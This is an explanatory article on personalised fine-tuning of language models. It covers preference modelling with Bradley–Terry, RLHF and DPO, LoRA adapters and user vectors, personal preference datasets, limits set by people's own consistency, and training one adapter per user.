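# Personalised fine-tuning of language models with adapters and individual preference data

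## What it means to fit a language model to one person

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that suit its users. This tuning normally draws on the judgements of many people and produces one model for everybody. Personalised fine-tuning adds a step in which developers adjust the model, or a component that steers it, with one person's user history, such as past writing, ratings, choices between answers and corrections to drafts. The shared model is called the base model, and its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed while developers add personal parts. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as producing the most probable answer given the question and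 the person's data, so two people may get different answers to the same question.

A made-up case in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) shows why someone might want a model fitted to one person. Two people ask a model for its view of gene editing. One wants clinical success rates, off-target effects and the risks of altering the human germline. The other wants to hear that gene editing is like an eraser for mistakes in a recipe, and that doctors are still testing it. A generic answer about promise and caution wouldn't be wrong, but it would suit neither of them.

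Real judgements split in the same way. Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two comparisons from a public dataset of summaries, each with 22 votes. For a post about a road trip, 11 people chose one summary and 11 the other. For a post about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same one. The even split is ambiguous, though. It could come from two camps with firm tastes or from 22 people who hardly cared, and only the two camps would leave a personalised model something to learn. (Whether a model ought to follow each person's taste is a separate dispute.)

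### How judgements become training

InstructGPT is a clear example of the usual recipe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the model with about 40 hired labellers. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write good answers to prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of an answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The same procedure works on one person's prose. *Small Is Enough* (2026) pairs a person's original text with an AI-written "shadow" of it and computes the training loss only over the person's words.

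People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so the next step uses preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one somebody preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula turns such choices into scores. If answer A has score $r(A)$ and answer B has score $r(B)$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

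Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

A reward model is a network that supplies these scores. Ouyang and colleagues took their supervised model, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the same answers appeared repeatedly, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it learned accidental patterns in the training examples that do not hold for new ones. Keeping all the pairs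 from one prompt together during training fixed the problem.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback then tunes the language model to produce answers that score well. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of its starting point, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting point, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalised. Without this term, the model could drift towards unusual answers for which the reward model's scores mean little.

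Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has a known exact solution: the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

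Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

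Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger for pairs the current model ranks wrongly. The method is practical for personalisation because it can train personal weights from one person's preference pairs with a single loss, without a second network or sampling answers during training.

### What pooling does to disagreement

None of these formulas includes a variable for the person who judged. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, and prove that a reward model fitted to pooled pairs without it ranks answers by their Borda count, the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers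 come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though poorer students need the information and the majority gains only a little from leaving it out.

Suppose 80% of those customers prefer the answer without the grant. Bradley–Terry then fits a score gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. It would fit the same gap if every customer preferred that answer four times in five. Even with more pooled pairs, we could not distinguish a divided population from one in which everyone has the same weak preference.

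Pooling can also favour an answer that few people much want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of people who read summaries. One group scores long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another reverses the scores for long and short. The third scores medium 1 and the others 0. In pooled comparisons, medium beats short 50.3% of the time and beats long equally often, so DPO ranks medium first, although its average score is 1 against 1.33 for each of the others. This narrow win depends on the third group, whose preference is mild; without that group, medium loses to both. Maximising the average score would not fix a shared model either, because long and short would tie, and a model that cannot tell the readers apart would often give them the wrong one.

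A pooled reward model's scores may not reflect disagreement between people. In theory, the model should at least give nearly equal scores to two answers on which people split evenly. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the scores of contested answers about as widely as those of answers on which annotators agreed, even when training used every annotator's label and not just the majority vote.

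### Adapters and LoRA

Storing a full copy of a large model for each person costs too much, so most personalised models now use adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a shared model. The method came from work on fitting models to tasks. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) wanted one shared model to serve a stream of tasks from cloud customers, so they froze the model and trained a separate adapter for each task.

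Their adapter is a bottleneck. It takes the list of $d$ numbers that represents each token inside the network, projects it down to a much shorter list of length $m$, applies a nonlinear function, projects it back up to $d$ and adds the result to the original list. Each module has $2md + d + m$ weights, and each layer of the network gets two modules. Because the projections start near zero, the adapted network at first behaves almost exactly like the original. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, adapters averaged 80.0 against 80.4 for retraining the whole model, while adding 3.6% as many weights per task. However, adapters slow the model down because they add steps that must run one after another. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that two adapter designs made single short requests to GPT-2 medium, a small early model, take 21% and 30% longer.

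Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds no steps. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. The factor $\alpha$ scales the correction. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ maps those to all $d$ outputs, so the correction can change the output in at most $r$ independent directions. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model.

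A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 LoRA for it has 4096 × 8 weights in each of $A$ and $B$, for a total of 65,536, or 0.4% of the matrix's weights. Doubling the rank doubles the count. If two matrices of this size are adapted in each of 32 layers, the adapter has about 4.2 million trainable weights, which is small compared with the base model but very large for fitting to thirty examples from one person.

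Adapters take up so little storage that keeping one per person is feasible. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues report that a rank-4 adapter takes 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. Storing one shared model and 100 adapters therefore takes 354 gigabytes, instead of 35 terabytes for 100 full models. An operator can also add $BA$ to $W$ before use so that the adapter doesn't slow down responses. However, the merged copy then serves only one person, and it can't easily process different people's requests together.

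Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to tasks, but this doesn't show whether a person's taste is equally low-rank. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that a model learns less new material with low-rank updates than with full fine-tuning, but its existing behaviour is also disturbed less.

### Where the personal information sits

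Information about a person can be stored in an adapter, but the prompt is the simplest place for it. Profile prompting adds a description of the person, or passages retrieved from the user history, before the question. This doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends when the text is removed.

An adapter stores information about the person in trained weights. Developers can train a single adapter on everyone's data and identify the current user in the input, or train a separate adapter for each person.

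A more compact method represents each person in a shared model with a user vector, which is a short list of numbers. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) inserts this vector between the two LoRA matrices, so that the correction becomes $B\,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\,A$. All users share the matrices $A$ and $B$, and the vector $z_u$ scales each of the $r$ directions up or down for user $u$. At rank 8, the vector has eight numbers, whereas a separate LoRA would need 65,536 for each weight matrix. An encoder computes a new person's vector from their interactions, without retraining $A$ or $B$. However, the vector can only rescale directions already learned from other people's data.

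Information about a user can also be stored outside the model that writes the answers, in a personal reward model, whose scores depend on which person is judging. Developers can use these scores to train an adapter, or to choose among finished answers without changing the language model. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) does the latter. It samples several candidates from a model with the user's retrieved history in the prompt, and a reward model trained for that user picks one. This personalises the prompt and the reward model but not the language model's weights.

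Results from profile prompting may not hold for models whose weights have been changed, because the two methods fail for different reasons. A model that does not follow a preference stated in its prompt may have missed the relevant line among thousands, whereas an adapter that does not follow the same preference either never learned it or learned something else.

### Four kinds of generalisation

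A personalised model has learned something useful only if it generalises beyond its training examples, which it can do in four ways.

The nearest test of generalisation uses new prompts from the same person. Testers hide part of the person's history during training and score the model on the hidden part. A model that overfits reproduces the choices or phrases it trained on and does poorly on the person's next ones. This overfitting can be hard to detect. When Ouyang and colleagues did supervised fine-tuning on pooled data, the loss on held-out text, which measures how well the model predicts the exact words, indicated overfitting after one pass, yet further passes improved both reward-model scores and human ratings.

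Personalisation is harder on topics that the person's training data doesn't cover. An adapter trained on somebody's restaurant reviews may learn the vocabulary of food along with a preference for blunt verdicts, and only the preference helps when the person asks about tax. Overfitting here means learning features of the subject matter as if they were features of the person. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared familiar and new topics by measuring how often an automatic judge preferred a method's answer to a reference answer. A method that trains one LoRA per person won 69.3% of comparisons on familiar topics. On five new topics (politics, music, finance, beauty and food), it won between 48% and 53%, an average drop of 19 points, even with five examples from the new topic to learn from. A method that retrieved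 history into the prompt started lower and fell by 18 points, so the drop is not specific to adapters.

A person's history also helps more when its topic is close to the new one, at least when the history is given in the prompt. In *MemoryCD* (2026), adding people's history with electronics cut GPT-5's average error on home and kitchen products from 0.43 to 0.30. Their history with books helped much less.

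A personalised model may work less well for new users, whose data was not part of the shared training, than for seen users, whose data was. This can happen wherever users share parts of the model, such as the matrices around a user vector, because those parts can fit the people in the training data too closely. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested personal reward models on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people from 75 countries judged model answers. The test used 643 seen and 643 new users, with fewer than four training examples each on average, and measured how often a model picked the answer that the person had preferred.

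| Reward model | Seen users, new prompts | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no personal part | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

VPL and PAL, two earlier personal reward models, both did worse on new users than a model that ignores who is judging. PAL was almost level with LoRe on seen users, so a test on those users alone would have hidden its weakness on new ones. Bose and colleagues interpret VPL's drop between seen and new users as overfitting, and PAL's drop is larger. The gap varies between tests, however. On summaries of Reddit posts, where each new user supplied 50 examples, PAL scored 64.1% on seen users and 64.9% on new ones. But that test had only 20 people in each group, which is a small sample of users even with thousands of judgements. Ouyang and colleagues' pooled reward model also did worse on new people, scoring 72.4%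 on labellers in its training set and 69.6% on held-out ones.

A fitted model may also fail to generalise to later dates. It may have treated a passing interest as a lasting one, which is overfitting to a period. Or the person may have changed, so that what the model learned was true but no longer is. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives some idea of how often interests last, using records of real behaviour and no model. Of 1,554 sustained interests, 77% kept being renewed and 13% faded. The count covers only sustained interests, so it probably makes people look steadier than they are.

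Guan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that benchmarks had no protocol for new people or for shifting preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) supplies one for shifting preferences. It spreads simulated conversations over a six-month calendar and includes the person's old preference as a tempting wrong answer. An adapter or a reward model can be tested in a similar way by training it on the earlier part of a person's history and scoring it on the later part. A random split is unsuitable because it puts later examples into the training set, which hides the change that the test should catch.

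## Collecting a person's preferences and checking what they can support

How much a model can learn about one person depends first on which questions that person answered and whether they would give the same answers again. No training method can make an adapter recover a preference missing from the data, or make a reward model reliably predict a choice the person might make differently tomorrow.

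### What a person can supply

The most common signal is a choice between two answers. The person has to read both, and the developer gets at most one bit of information. Picking the best of four answers yields three preference pairs, but all three share a winner, so they provide less information than three separate questions would. Asking how strong the preference is adds almost no work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Its participants were paid 14 dollars an hour and spent about half an hour building a profile from their own ChatGPT history and judging up to 15 pairs of answers. Some methods assume hundreds of examples per person, which would take much longer to collect this way.

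Ratings give more information per answer than pairwise choices. In the PRISM dataset, people placed each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Four ratings give up to six preference pairs and show how far apart the person placed the answers. But one person's 70 may be another's 50, so it is safer to compare ratings only when they come from the same person.

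Edits to a draft provide even more information. If someone changes "utilise" to "use" and deletes the last paragraph, the two versions form a preference pair that differs only where the person made a change, and the edited version can also serve as a target for supervised fine-tuning. Editing takes effort, though people would often edit the draft anyway. Edits can also be hard to interpret. The person may have deleted the paragraph because it was false, badly written or irrelevant to that day's email, and may have left a sentence unchanged only because they were in a hurry.

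Using a person's past writing requires no new work from them. It shows how they write, which suits a model that drafts their emails but may not suit one that answers their questions, since plenty of people who write long messages hate reading them. Text in which people describe what they like is more useful. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues put users' past reviews and descriptions of the items into GPT-5's prompt and asked it to recommend products and books. It did about as well as a conventional recommender trained on roughly a million interactions, though that total covers all users, not each person. Cruz and colleagues favour the plausible explanation that a review mentions characteristics many items share, whereas a click records a single choice. The result concerns profile prompting for shopping, and an adapter trained on the same reviews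 might not do as well.

Developers can also ask people directly what they value. PRISM's participants each wrote two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. Such statements are easy to collect, but someone has to work out what "I value tradition" implies for a question about mortgages. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) tested this step with 152 profiles from a representative national survey and 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict. The profiles used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of basic values, such as security and self-direction. Putting only the values relevant to each question in the prompt worked better than including the whole profile. The best results came from combining that selective prompt with either a LoRA trained by DPO or activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal numbers while it runs.

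Facts about a person are a poor substitute for that person's judgements of answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared an answer written with their own memories in the prompt against one written without them, on pairs where the memories had substantially changed the answer. When the model was given ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the model was told to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

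People also seem to prefer being asked what they like. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. The participants preferred methods that use explicit judgements or stated preferences to methods that infer their tastes from demographics, chat history or a psychological profile, even though inference generally takes them less effort.

*Towards an End-to-End Personal Fine-Tuning Framework for AI Value Alignment* (2024), by Watson and colleagues, describes a ten-module system meant to collect preferences quickly enough for ordinary users. It first searches for text, images or video for the person to judge, using prompts such as "show me things you think I would approve/disapprove of". It ends by producing a "token", here meaning a portable key to a list of numbers that encodes the person's values. A hotel's AI system, for example,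 could send the token to a server, load the model settings stored under it and answer accordingly. Watson and colleagues want the whole process to take at most 30 minutes.

Much of this is still a plan. The paper does not settle how to make such a list of numbers substantially change a model's behaviour. For now, the token selects a subset of annotated text that developers can use for fine-tuning. The pilot combined an interface for eliciting values with a mechanism for fine-tuning language models. Watson and colleagues conclude that the framework makes elicitation and personalisation less complex, but this does not show that the fitted model has learned the person's values. Testing that would require further judgements from the same people, kept out of training.

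Their later *Choice Vectors* (2025) asks people only for binary choices. This is about as easy as the task can be, but a binary choice can't record that somebody has no preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 usable judgements were ties. A two-button interface would have recorded these ties as preferences, and an adapter trained on them would be fitting nearly random labels.

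### What the main datasets contain

Few researchers collect their own data, so the same datasets recur in work on personalisation. These datasets differ in ways that affect which conclusions a result can support.

PRISM is the most varied by nationality. Its builders recruited 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States to match the census, and the rest through 33 country-specific studies. The sample still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. Each participant wrote a prompt and rated answers from up to four of 21 language models, then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn. Because everyone wrote their own prompts, two people rarely judged the same pair of answers, so it is hard to separate differences in taste from differences in topic. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model trained on pooled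 data can still learn some personal taste, because a prompt contains clues about who wrote it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset built partly to fill that gap. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of a prompt and its answers, and 44% of all judgements include a written explanation. The dataset also has far more data from some individuals. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) selected 200 of its English-language annotators with at least 50 usable pairs each, and the median was 225 pairs per person.

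The other datasets are more specialised. Reddit TL;DR contains human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. PersonalLLM uses simulated users instead of human judges, each a different weighted mix of ten existing reward models. LaMP gathers people's past texts and ratings for tasks such as writing a headline in an author's style, but it doesn't include choices between model answers.

| Dataset | Size | Data from each person | Source of the preferences |
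|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people, 68,371 ratings | About 5 conversations and 46 ratings on average | Human ratings |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons, five countries | Median of 225 pairs in a subset of 200 active annotators | Human choices |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 people in Bose and colleagues' test | 50 examples from each new user in that test | Human choices |
| PersonalLLM | About 10,000 prompts, eight answers each | As much as the developer cares to simulate | Simulated |
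| LaMP | Seven tasks | Past texts or ratings, depending on the task | Human history, no choices between answers |

The simulated users in PersonalLLM are an imperfect substitute for real people, because a fixed mix of reward models always ranks the same responses the same way, and no real person is that consistent. Each simulated user's preferences are also a weighted sum of ten scores, so a vector of ten numbers can describe them exactly. A method that shares a few directions between users will therefore score well on PersonalLLM whether or not human preferences have that form.

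### Why the candidate answers have to differ

A comparison gives information only about features on which the two answers differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of somebody who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose that religious language adds two points to an answer's score for one person and takes two points off for another. If both see a religious reply and a secular one that are otherwise equally good, then under the Bradley–Terry model the first person picks the religious reply 88% of the time and the second 12%. If both replies are secular, the weight on religious language is multiplied by a difference of zero, so any weight fits the data equally well, however many such pairs the two people judge.

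Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The team had selected three of the answers to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position. Two of the dimensions came from the World Values Survey, which were traditional against secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression. People's choices spread widely in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular-rational and towards self-expression. The range of the models' answers covered only 41% of the human scores.

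Developers usually collect preferences over answers drawn independently from one model. On average, a set of four such answers contained at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably help, because a model can phrase the same outlook in many ways. Using many models did not reliably help either. When Zhang and colleagues trained on PRISM's original answers from 21 models, neither supervised fine-tuning nor DPO could learn preferences along these dimensions, and steering by prompt did no better.

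Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which means choosing candidate answers so that including one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. A single prompt asks one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", so that each new response can differ from those already written. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%. Training on the resulting data also worked better than training on answers from all 21 models.

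Answers written to be different provoke more disagreement than the answers people ordinarily get, though it's hard to say how large a problem this is. Someone who reliably picks the religious reply over the secular one may have no steady preference between two ordinary replies, which are mostly what a deployed model will be choosing between. The prompt is also worded to produce diverse values, and may do less to vary length, tone or use of jargon, which matter a lot to many people.

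### Disagreement, consistency and room for personalisation

Even with well-chosen candidates, there may be nothing personal to learn. That depends on disagreement between people, which is how often two people choose differently from the same pair of answers, and consistency within a person, which is how often one person makes the same choice when shown the pair again. If two people disagree no more often than one person changes their own choice, a personal model won't improve on a shared one.

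Asking the same 22 people again would show why they split 11 to 11 on the Reddit summaries. Nearly all of them would repeat their choices if they had firm preferences, but only about half would if they didn't much care. The 2,582 shared sets in Community Alignment can't settle this alone, because they show only how much annotators disagree with each other.

Room for personalisation puts a number on this. It is the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a person and how well that person's own consistency would allow. Suppose a pooled model predicts someone's choices correctly 75% of the time, and the person repeats the same choice 85% of the time. One might take 85% as the ceiling, but both the original choice and the repeat can be slips. Let $c$ be the chance that any one choice matches the person's settled preference. Two choices agree if both match it or both miss it, so the repeat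 rate is

$$R = c^2 + (1-c)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c = \frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}.$$

With $R = 0.85$, $c$ is about 0.92. A model that perfectly captured the person's settled preferences would therefore predict about 92% of their choices, which leaves room for a 17-point improvement.

The calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely on every pair. If the second assumption is wrong, the true ceiling is lower. For example, a person might be certain about 70% of pairs and choose at random on the other 30%. They would still repeat 85% of their choices (all of the 70%, plus half of the 30%), but the best possible prediction would be right only 85% of the time, leaving 10 points of room. In general, the ceiling lies between $R$ and the value that the formula gives. Independence can also fail, because people who remember their first answer and stick to it look more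 consistent than they are, which makes the estimated ceiling too high.

There are few real measurements of how often people repeat their preferences between AI answers, and the best one here shows a low rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Repeat rate | Implied ceiling |
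|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59–71% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74–85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68–80% |

The ceilings come from applying the reasoning above to the published counts. They are rough because, with 75 comparisons, the true overall repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%. They may also be a little low, since a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Even so, the table shows that these people slipped much more often when their preference was slight, so the assumption of equal errors is wrong for them. It also shows that a personal model scoring 90% on such data would probably owe its score to a leak between the training and test data.

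The same study's reward model takes retrieved memories as input when it scores answers, but uses the same weights for everyone. It predicted 72.8% of choices when tested only on strong preferences from people outside its training set. The ceiling is 74% to 85%, so a crude estimate is that further personalisation has room to improve accuracy by between 1 and 12 percentage points.

Agreement rates from different tasks aren't directly comparable, so figures from other studies can't fill the gaps. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of pairs of answers. That is higher than the rate at which people in another study agreed with their own earlier choices, probably because the pairs in *TaP* were easier to judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale,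 and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. On a preference scale, a one-point change is enough to turn a slight preference into a tie.

Noise in a person's preference data can also look like individual taste. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared individual users' rankings of language models with the aggregate ranking. With one scoring method, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation near zero or below. With Elo ratings, a method borrowed from chess, the average was 0.43. Some of the low correlation surely reflects taste, but a ranking based on one person's few comparisons would correlate weakly with the aggregate even if everybody had the same taste. The difference between the two averages also suggests that the scoring method matters a great deal.

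Eldagla and colleagues looked for individual taste more directly, in reward models. They gave each user a shared set of scoring weights plus a personal correction, then measured how much accuracy on held-out pairs fell without the corrections. On Community Alignment, accuracy changed by only 0.07 points, with an uncertainty of 0.19. The result was no better for annotators with 200 or more pairs each. For new users, corrections fitted to five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the shared weights alone. In PRISM, weights fitted to a person worked no better for that person than weights fitted to someone else chosen at random.

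A null result like this could mean that there is little to find or that the method can't find it. To check, Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users with known, conflicting tastes. One shared set of weights predicted 52% of those users' choices, and personal weights predicted 91%. They also planted an artificial preference in PRISM's data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So each person's data is enough to reveal a strong taste, at least of the kind they planted. The method could still miss weaker tastes, or tastes that the underlying frozen reward model doesn't represent in a usable form.

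The paper also reports that, according to correspondence with LoRe's developers, a bug in the released data-preparation code inflated LoRe's published accuracies, including 71% for both seen and new users on PRISM. On corrected data from Community Alignment, LoRe overfit, reaching 99.5% on its training pairs but 61% on held-out ones, below the 64% of the reward model it started from. The shared weights of Eldagla and colleagues scored 67% without the personal part.

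Kirk and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned models on ratings from real people. Fine-tuning on each person's PRISM ratings gave only a marginal gain over fine-tuning on everyone's ratings together.

Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, is much more optimistic. The study concerns routers, which pick one of several models' answers without changing any model's weights. It compares them with always using the single model that people like best on average, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. A router that uses only the prompt has a predicted win rate of 54%, and one that also uses the user's preferences has 65%, so most of the gain comes from knowing the person. Describing the user's preferences in the best average model's prompt did about as well as personalised routing, and combining the two did better than either. *TasteRoute*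 (2026) found a similarly small benefit from the prompt alone in video generation, where a router picked the best generator 39.9% of the time, against 36.6% for always using the same one.

Knowing the user helped much more here than in Eldagla and colleagues' work, probably in part because answers from different models vary more than two samples from the same model. The router also chooses after seeing the finished answers; choosing a model in advance worked less well. But Zervas scored the routers using estimates of each user's preferences, so the 65% is a prediction, not a count of people who chose the routed answer. If the estimates reflect noise as well as taste, they will exaggerate both how much people differ and how much routing helps. Eldagla and colleagues used a harder test, scoring their models on choices that people had made and the models had not seen.

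### Which comparison to ask for next

The choice of questions matters when a person will answer only a dozen. One way to need fewer questions is to learn fewer things about the person. Boston University's *Teaching AI to Personalize* describes PReF, a method that learns from a handful of comparisons how much a user cares about traits such as humour, brevity and formality.

Preference collection can also skip questions whose answers are already implied. Active learning, the usual approach to choosing training examples, asks about the pair of answers the model is least certain about. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can be uncertain about a pair even when the person's earlier choices have settled it. Their method, MPG-DPO, uses a cheap automatic evaluator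 to score answers on five qualities: correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning. The method then works out which trade-offs between those qualities are consistent with the person's past choices.

Suppose, for example, that a person puts weights $w_1$ on correctness and $w_2$ on conciseness. If they chose an answer that was 0.3 better on correctness and 0.1 worse on conciseness, then $0.3w_1 \geq 0.1w_2$, so conciseness matters to them at most three times as much as correctness. If they also chose an answer that was 0.1 worse on correctness and 0.2 better on conciseness, then $0.2w_2 \geq 0.1w_1$, so conciseness matters at least half as much as correctness. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ is therefore between 0.5 and 3.

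If answer A in a new pair is 0.2 better on correctness and 0.05 worse on conciseness, it wins at every ratio in that range, so there is no need to ask the person. If A is still 0.2 better on correctness but also 0.2 worse on conciseness, it wins when the ratio is below 1 and loses when it is above 1. Asking about that pair is useful because the reply will limit the range to one side of 1. MPG-DPO applies this method in five dimensions and allows for error in the predicted scores. For each prompt, it generates eight answers, discards any that another answer beats under every permitted trade-off, and picks the pair for which the permitted trade-offs give the most strongly conflicting results. It then uses the person's choice to update both the range of trade-offs and the language model's LoRA weights.

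With the same number of questions, summaries from a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat human-written ones 65.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for ordinary DPO on freshly generated pairs. The win rate was 64.4% when the learned trade-offs were replaced with a fixed rule that treats an answer as better only if it is better on every quality, so learning the individual trade-offs added about one percentage point.

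However, a language model, Kimi-K3, supplied the preferences, and no people took part. To test personalisation, Zhang, Huang and colleagues used three other language models as stand-ins for users with different tastes, and each stand-in also judged the result of its own training. MPG-DPO beat the best alternative by 0.1 to 1.3 points. For one stand-in, the lead was smaller than the variation between training runs.

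The method would probably work less well with real people, because it treats past choices as constraints and real people sometimes answer inconsistently. It discards a new choice only if that choice clearly contradicts every trade-off it currently permits, so it is less likely to discard early choices than late ones. If a person's second answer was a mistake, the range of permitted trade-offs may exclude the true one, and the method will then stop asking the questions that would expose the mistake. At the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, mistakes among the first dozen answers are close to certain.

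It may be worth using one of the dozen questions to repeat a pair the person has already judged. One repeat reveals almost nothing about one person's consistency, but across a thousand users it would estimate the average repeat rate to within about three percentage points. That rate determines the range in which the ceiling on a personal model's accuracy must lie.

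## Training an adapter for one person

The simplest personal adapter is a LoRA trained only on one person's history. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built one for each of 100 people. They called the method One PEFT Per User, after parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the family of methods that includes LoRA. Later papers use the method as a standard comparison.

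### The steps and the choices

Developers first fine-tune the base model on the task itself, such as tagging films, using other people's data. The adapter then doesn't have to learn the task as well as the person's preferences from that person's few dozen examples. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, chose the right film tag 3% of the time as released, 47% after task training on other people's data, and 62% with a personal adapter added. Anyone who skips task training and compares the final score with the 3% will credit the person's data with gains that came from learning the task.

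Tan and colleagues train a LoRA on the task and merge it into the base model, and *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) still does this. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, instead start each personal LoRA from a copy of the pooled LoRA, so the model runs with only one adapter.

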